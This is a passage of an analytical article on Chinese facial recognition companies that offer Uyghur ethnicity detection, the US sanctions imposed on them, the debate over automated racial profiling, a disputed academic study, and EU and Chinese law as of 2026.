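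Hikvision had also hired Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its human rights record. It never published his report, but a press statement implied that the company had not knowingly taken part in abuses. IPVM later obtained a speech in which Prosper admitted that Hikvision's contracts with Xinjiang police targeted Uyghurs. He called this a problem but said he was "very, very comfortable" with his conclusion. He attributed the company's policies to a "blind spot".

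### The US sanctions

The United States first responded with export controls on 9 October 2019, when the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang and eight were companies, including Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua.

CloudWalk was not among them, but the department added it on 5 June 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). The claim in The China Project's 2023 article that CloudWalk had escaped US sanctions is therefore wrong. In December 2021 the Treasury also imposed investment bans on all four start-ups.

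| Company | Entity List | Investment ban | On the Pentagon's list, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | October 2019 | 10 December 2021 | Yes |
| Megvii | October 2019 | 16 December 2021 | No |
| Yitu | October 2019 | 16 December 2021 | Yes |
| CloudWalk | June 2020 | 16 December 2021 | Yes |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the same grounds for all 28 entities, describing them as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The grounds include neither ethnicity classification nor policing in the rest of China, so the listing does not corroborate what the Times reported about cities such as Hangzhou. To list an organisation, officials also need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific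 facts, that it is acting against US interests. The responsible committee can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control. A supplier now needs a licence to send such goods to a listed company, even from another country or between firms inside China. For most items, officials presume they will refuse the licence. But the rule doesn't stop a listed company from selling its own products to the Chinese police or anyone else.

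The investment bans prohibit Americans from buying or selling certain publicly traded securities connected with the companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse* (2021), which announced SenseTime's ban, states that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed programs to determine ethnicity "with a particular focus on identifying ethnic Uyghurs". It cites patent applications that highlighted the ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

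Six days later, the U.S. Department of the Treasury published *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, which covers the other three start-ups and Leon. The Treasury accused Megvii's subsidiary of developing software that could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the authorities. It also alleged that CloudWalk designed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and to alert the authorities if too many people gathered in one place.

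Some of these official statements seem to repeat published reports rather than independently confirm them. The charge against Megvii closely resembles IPVM's story about the Uyghur alarm. The allegation against Yitu uses two phrases from the Times article, saying that its technology "looks exclusively for Uyghurs" and is part of China's "rapidly expanding networks of surveillance cameras". The Treasury had used the first phrase six days earlier for a different system, Xinjiang's central policing platform, and that time it did credit press reports. The government may have had its own evidence, but readers shouldn't count these passages as a second source.

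SenseTime said it "strongly" opposed the ban and called the accusations "unfounded". It regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension", according to Futuriom's *China AI Firm's IPO Stalls After U.S. Criticism* (2021). Hikvision had made a similar complaint that June, saying it was a target "simply because we happen to be headquartered in China".

### What the sanctions changed

The measures disrupted some of the companies' plans. Soon after the 2019 listing, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing a joint project with SenseTime, according to a Bloomberg report cited by WorldECR (2019). Megvii failed to complete a share sale in 2019 and then sought a listing in Shanghai, according to *China's Megvii kick-starts IPO on Shanghai's Star Market* (Tudor-Ackroyd, 2021).

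SenseTime's share sale stalled briefly after the investment ban, but *US sanctioned China’s top facial recognition firm over Uyghur concerns* (The Guardian, 2022) reported that the company had raised millions by early January 2022. The ban applied only to Americans, so other investors could still buy the shares. Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project told the newspaper that the ban was "a huge leap in leverage", though she wanted the government to do more.

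Export controls could in principle hamper ethnicity classification, because much of this software has run on American chips. The Huawei-Megvii test used processors from the US chipmaker NVIDIA. So did the Hikvision technology in the Chengmai contract, more than three years after the US government restricted sales to Hikvision. NVIDIA told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". The restrictions had not kept American hardware out of these systems, but the chips may have come from old stock or through a reseller, so their presence doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules.

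There is no good evidence that the sanctions made any company give up ethnicity classification. Hikvision says it removed the function, but also says it began phasing it out before the listing. Police in Shanghai were still able to commission Uyghur detection in 2023, when all four start-ups were under both kinds of restriction.

SenseTime's business has changed a great deal since then. In the first half of 2026 it made its first profit since going public, about 620 million yuan, though it still reported a loss of 390 million yuan on its own adjusted measure. SenseTime (2026) attributes nearly 80% of its revenue in that period to generative AI. Revenue for the first nine months rose 30.4% to 3.79 billion yuan, according to SenseTime (2026). The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported in *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) that 46.3% of the money owed to the company had been overdue or outstanding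 for more than three years.

These results show that a sanctioned company could recover and that face recognition can now make up only a small part of its sales, but not whether SenseTime still sells ethnicity classification.

All four start-ups have also appeared on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". Reuters' *Pentagon calls out Chinese companies it says are helping Beijing’s military* reported Megvii's addition in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk but not Megvii. Megvii is also not among the names the notice removes from the January 2025 list, so the Pentagon must have dropped it before that list came out. The notice lists companies for their links to the Chinese state and military, and its entries for the three start-ups do not mention Uyghurs.

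## The debate over automated racial profiling

The US sanctions concerned repression in Xinjiang, but the Times had made a wider claim, calling police use of the software "the first known example of a government intentionally using artificial intelligence for racial profiling". The China Project quotes the sentence, and AFP's story, published by Hong Kong Free Press as *Authorities using facial recognition tech to track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019), attributes the judgement to unnamed experts.

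### Was China first?

Police elsewhere could already search video for people by skin colour. Type Investigations' *IBM used NYPD surveillance footage to develop technology* (2018), a joint investigation with The Intercept, drew on confidential IBM documents and interviews with engineers. IBM's software took stills from street cameras and tagged them with details such as clothing colour, so officers could search hours of footage quickly. The New York police gave IBM footage of thousands of people without their knowledge. By 2012 IBM was using such images to develop searches by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone, and in 2013 it released some of these features in a product. A 2017 version had the ethnicity tags "Asian", "Black" and "White".

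The New York police said they had told their testers not to use the skin tone feature and had later rejected an upgrade because it could search by ethnicity. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher on the project, called this misleading, saying IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had said they didn't want it. Campus police at California State University, Northridge, did use the feature. A captain confirmed that officers filtered footage by clothing colour, hair colour and skin tone, and said such features had helped detectives find two suspects in a sexual assault case.

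At least one American police force was using AI to search for people by skin tone before April 2019. But the Northridge detectives started with a crime and were looking for particular suspects. Racial profiling usually means that a person's race is the reason for police attention. Gizmodo's *'Automated Racism'* (2019) reports that the database in Sanmenxia had a field called "rec_uygur" alongside fields for gender and sunglasses. The software filled it in for passers-by whether or not anyone had reported a crime.

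A search filter can still lead to profiling. Jerome Greco of New York's Legal Aid Society imagined police entering a vague description, such as a young black man in a hoodie, and stopping someone who happened to be walking a few blocks away. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, feared that after a terrorist attack officers would assume the attacker was Muslim and search stored video for anyone who looked Muslim. In both cases an officer has to decide to run a search, whereas a standing alert for Uyghurs makes every Uyghur a police matter by default.

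Evidence from Xinjiang is a bigger problem for the Times's claim. Gizmodo cites a report from early 2018 that police there had used facial recognition to track Muslims since 2017, with an alert when someone went more than 300 metres from home or work. Police had to know where each person lived and worked, so the system probably matched faces to a list of names. But if officials put people on the list because of their ethnicity or religion, this was also a government using AI for racial profiling, and it was publicly known a year before Mozur's article.

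It is safer to say only that China is the first country whose police are known to have used software to pick out one ethnic group by appearance, as a routine check on everyone who passes a camera. Asher-Schapiro reports that police in New York, Italy and New Zealand have sought technology to filter faces by race or ethnicity, but Caitlin Bishop of the campaign group Privacy International told him that nothing matched the scale and centralisation of the Chinese approach.

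### Would better accuracy help?

Much criticism of face recognition concerns accidental bias. For example, a system trained on too few dark-skinned faces misidentifies dark-skinned people more often, even though its developer wanted it to work equally well for everyone. More varied training data can reduce this problem. A Uyghur alarm treats people differently because the customer asked for a system that does so, and more varied data makes it better at finding Uyghurs.

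When asked about deliberate racial profiling, companies have sometimes pointed to the use of more diverse data, which addresses accidental bias. When Type Investigations and The Intercept asked IBM how its software might be used for racial profiling, the company mentioned its work on the "lack of diverse data to train AI systems". The academic publisher Wiley defended a paper on classifying Uyghur faces by saying that research benefited from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects".

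Better accuracy would mainly benefit people who aren't Uyghur. In Sanmenxia, the software flagged someone as Uyghur 2,834 times, according to Gizmodo. If that number covers the same month as the 500,000 checks, the software flagged about one check in 176. Even if every flag was wrong, the police were bothering few non-Uyghur residents. Perfect software would spare those residents, but it would also identify every Uyghur the current version misses.

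Liz O'Sullivan, who had worked on labelling images for the AI company Clarifai, told Asher-Schapiro that she feared an "increasingly precise" system that the authorities could use against minorities. Errors also cause harm, since the police can stop someone the system has wrongly flagged. But fixing them doesn't answer the main objection, which is that the police have no good reason to treat a correctly identified Uyghur as a suspect.

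### Counter-terrorism, control and persecution

Beijing cites terrorism as its reason. *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019), which China's State Council Information Office issued a month before the Times report, counts thousands of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016. It also describes a March 2014 attack far from Xinjiang, at the railway station in Kunming, in China's southwest, where eight people from Xinjiang with knives killed 31 people and injured 141. That attack is the best argument for looking beyond Xinjiang, because police in other provinces can't assume that the danger stays in one region.

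But it doesn't justify an alarm for every Uyghur. If, for illustration, 1,000 of China's 11 million Uyghurs were planning attacks, software that recognised Uyghurs perfectly would still flag about 11,000 people for each attacker. The government's paper also lists Muslim clerics whom militants stabbed or shot, and the software would flag Uyghur clerics as well as their Uyghur attackers.

Beijing has made little attempt to defend this use of the software. In a paper on terrorism, the Chinese government maintains that its laws target no region, ethnic group or religion, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project. *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology* (2023), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accuses The New York Times of having "smeared the country". It also quotes Qin An, an official of the China Society of Police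 Law, who said that China forbids any abuse of the technology, "let alone the so-called 'tracking of ethnic groups'". If he is right, the police were seeking something forbidden when they issued tenders for Uyghur detection.

Suppliers argue that they make products and can't control what customers do with them. This is reasonable for an ordinary camera, which can watch a car park or a mosque. It is much less convincing for a function that detects Uyghurs, because the company had to decide to develop it. Hikvision's statement that it removed the function shows that the maker can also take it away. A commenter on IPVM's article about the Hikvision camera asked whether Chinese companies are free to refuse what the state wants. They may not be, at least not openly, but SenseTime was able to sell its stake in a Xinjiang policing business, so they seem to have some choice.

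Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch considers even "racial profiling" too mild a term. She told IPVM that Uyghur detection used automated technology to target one group "for the purpose of persecution". The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity.

Wang's argument is strong for Xinjiang, where being Uyghur could lead to detention without trial and surveillance helped the authorities decide whom to detain. It is harder to prove for Hangzhou or Sanmenxia, where the evidence proves profiling but makes persecution only a reasonable suspicion, because the public records don't cover what officers did after a flag. The same state runs the cameras and the camps, so a Uyghur in Hangzhou can't know which purpose a label will serve, even if, as a defender of the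 police could say, a label in a database deprives nobody of a fundamental right.

### A full ban or a partial one

After the Hikvision story, IPVM said Western countries should consider "regulating or outlawing" technologies that aim to automate racial profiling. The director of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, called cameras that pick people out by ethnicity "perfect tools of oppression". Shazeda Ahmed, then a visiting researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, warned that technology sold abroad would carry Chinese conceptions of race. She said China lacked the critical discussion of racism that the United States was having.

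Supporters of a partial ban can point to two legitimate uses. Developers need faces labeled by ethnicity to test whether face recognition works equally well for every ethnic group. Detectives may also be looking for a suspect whose appearance a witness has described.

Developers can run their tests without ethnicity classification, because volunteers can state their own ethnicity. The detectives have a stronger case, and the Northridge captain said the filters saved "a ton of time". But he was talking about all the filters together, and the clothing colour filter may have saved most of that time. A search by ethnicity is also only quick if software has already labelled everyone in the footage, including people who had nothing to do with the crime. Once those labels exist, turning the search into an alarm takes little more than a change of settings. A law that allowed the search but not the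 alarm would depend on the police to restrain themselves. That favours banning ethnicity labels on public cameras altogether, even though some investigations would be slower.

### The dispute over research

University researchers have also built Uyghur classifiers. In 2018 a Wiley journal published *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, co-written by Wanquan Liu of Curtin University in Australia. According to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*, the researchers photographed 100 Uyghur, 100 Tibetan and 100 Korean students, all aged 18 to 22, at Dalian Minzu University, a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. They found that an area of the face including the eyes, nose and mouth best predicted a student's group, with 78% accuracy.

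In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper because of how others were likely to use the technology, according to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*. Wiley replied that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology". But the authors had written that face recognition had great potential in "border control, customs check, and public security", according to The Jakarta Post's *Aussie uni says Chinese Uyghur study breached ethics code* (2021). The Chinese government had funded the work.

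Consent became the other issue. In August 2021 Curtin found that Liu had not obtained informed consent or the ethical approvals he needed, and asked Wiley to retract the paper. The authors had sent Wiley a consent form and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, both of which IPVM obtained. The form was undated and unsigned, and didn't tell students that the study would try to identify their ethnicity. The letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper.

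Wiley did not accept Curtin's case in full. In a January 2022 publisher's note, it removed Curtin's name from the paper but stated that the authors did have ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University. The journal's "expression of concern", a formal warning to readers, is instead about when the data were collected. According to *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024), the authors said they had collected the data in 2014, yet images from the same set had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper. The authors gave no further information to resolve the discrepancy. In March 2024, nearly five years after the controversy began, the journal corrected its warning but had not retracted the paper.

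The engineering body IEEE retracted a separate study that used the same faces. It said the database had been deleted and the authors had not answered its question about consent. Neither reason is an objection to classifying people as Uyghur, so IEEE might not have retracted the paper if the researchers had provided signed consent forms and kept the database.

Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium who campaigned for the Wiley retraction, thinks this misses the point. He told IPVM that calling technology neutral was "moral disengagement", and asked whether anyone needs models that track groups as vulnerable as Uyghurs and Tibetans. Consent can't settle that question, because the 100 Uyghur students could agree to the use of their own photographs, but not on behalf of the people a classifier would later pick out. It is also doubtful that a Uyghur student in China could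 freely refuse. The biometrics researcher Anil Jain, however, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange". His warning is persuasive for face recognition in general, but less so for a study whose main product is a better way to tell Uyghurs from other people.

Researchers as a group were divided when the journal Nature surveyed 480 of them in 2020. They worked on facial recognition, computer vision and AI, and two-thirds were from Europe and North America. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* gives the main results:

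| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Research on vulnerable populations | 71% said it is or may be unethical; about a quarter accepted it with consent |
| Research on sensitive traits such as ethnicity | About 15% opposed it entirely; over 40% wanted informed consent |
| Use of people's images in research | 193 of 480 (40%) wanted specific informed consent |
| Real-time mass surveillance with facial recognition | Over 40% wanted a ban |

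Many survey respondents had doubts about studies of vulnerable groups, but few wanted to end all research on traits such as ethnicity. Both questions apply to a Uyghur classifier, because it identifies members of a vulnerable group by ethnicity. The survey can't show what researchers in China thought, and respondents may care more about ethics than colleagues who didn't answer.

### The law in 2026

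Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or certain other traits. An alarm that detects members of one ethnic group seems clearly covered, although the list includes "race" but not "ethnicity".

The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, the exception would let European police categorize people in ways the Act otherwise forbids. The Act's preamble supports a narrower reading, because its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour. A skin tone filter like the one at Northridge might fit the exception, but a standing alarm for members of an ethnic group would be much harder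 to justify. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

China came close to adopting its own limit. In August 2023 its internet regulator published draft rules on facial recognition, with a provision on analysing race, ethnicity and religion. Conventus Law's *Facing the Future* translates it as a prohibition "except where required by statutory conditions" or with the person's consent. Global Times gives broader exceptions, for national security, public safety and emergencies. The South China Morning Post's *China to tighten the rules on use of facial recognition technology* also describes the draft as permitting such analysis for national security. The police would probably have relied on these exceptions, so the provision would mainly have restrained businesses.

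The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), dropped even that limit. None of their 20 articles mentions race, ethnicity or religion. They took effect on 1 June 2025 and were still on the Chinese government's website in June 2026. *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (Gong and Luo, 2025) describes the removal of "several detail-oriented provisions" from the draft as part of an effort to regulate the technology without stifling it.

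The final rules may not cover ethnicity classification. They define facial recognition as technology that uses facial information to distinguish an individual's identity, and software that only labels faces as Uyghur does not obviously fit that definition. The system in Shanghai's Xuhui district would fit it, because it also matches faces to files. The rules also exempt research and algorithm training, so they would not stop a laboratory from building a new Uyghur classifier, though other privacy laws might.

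It is less clear whether the rules bind the police, because they do not settle whether state agencies are exempt (Gülen, 2025). But they contain no express exemption, and Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) describes cameras that compare faces with police lists of fugitives as a typical use covered by the rules. If the firm is right, police need a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", must assess the effect on people's rights, and must register a system once it stores the faces of 100,000 people.

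These duties leave the police a lot of freedom. The rules allow facial recognition cameras in public places when public security requires them, and Baker McKenzie explains that collecting images only for that purpose doesn't require consent. The Ministry of Public Security issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, and the police help enforce them. A Uyghur in Shanghai who objected to the cameras could file a complaint under Article 17, but the police are among the authorities that might handle it.
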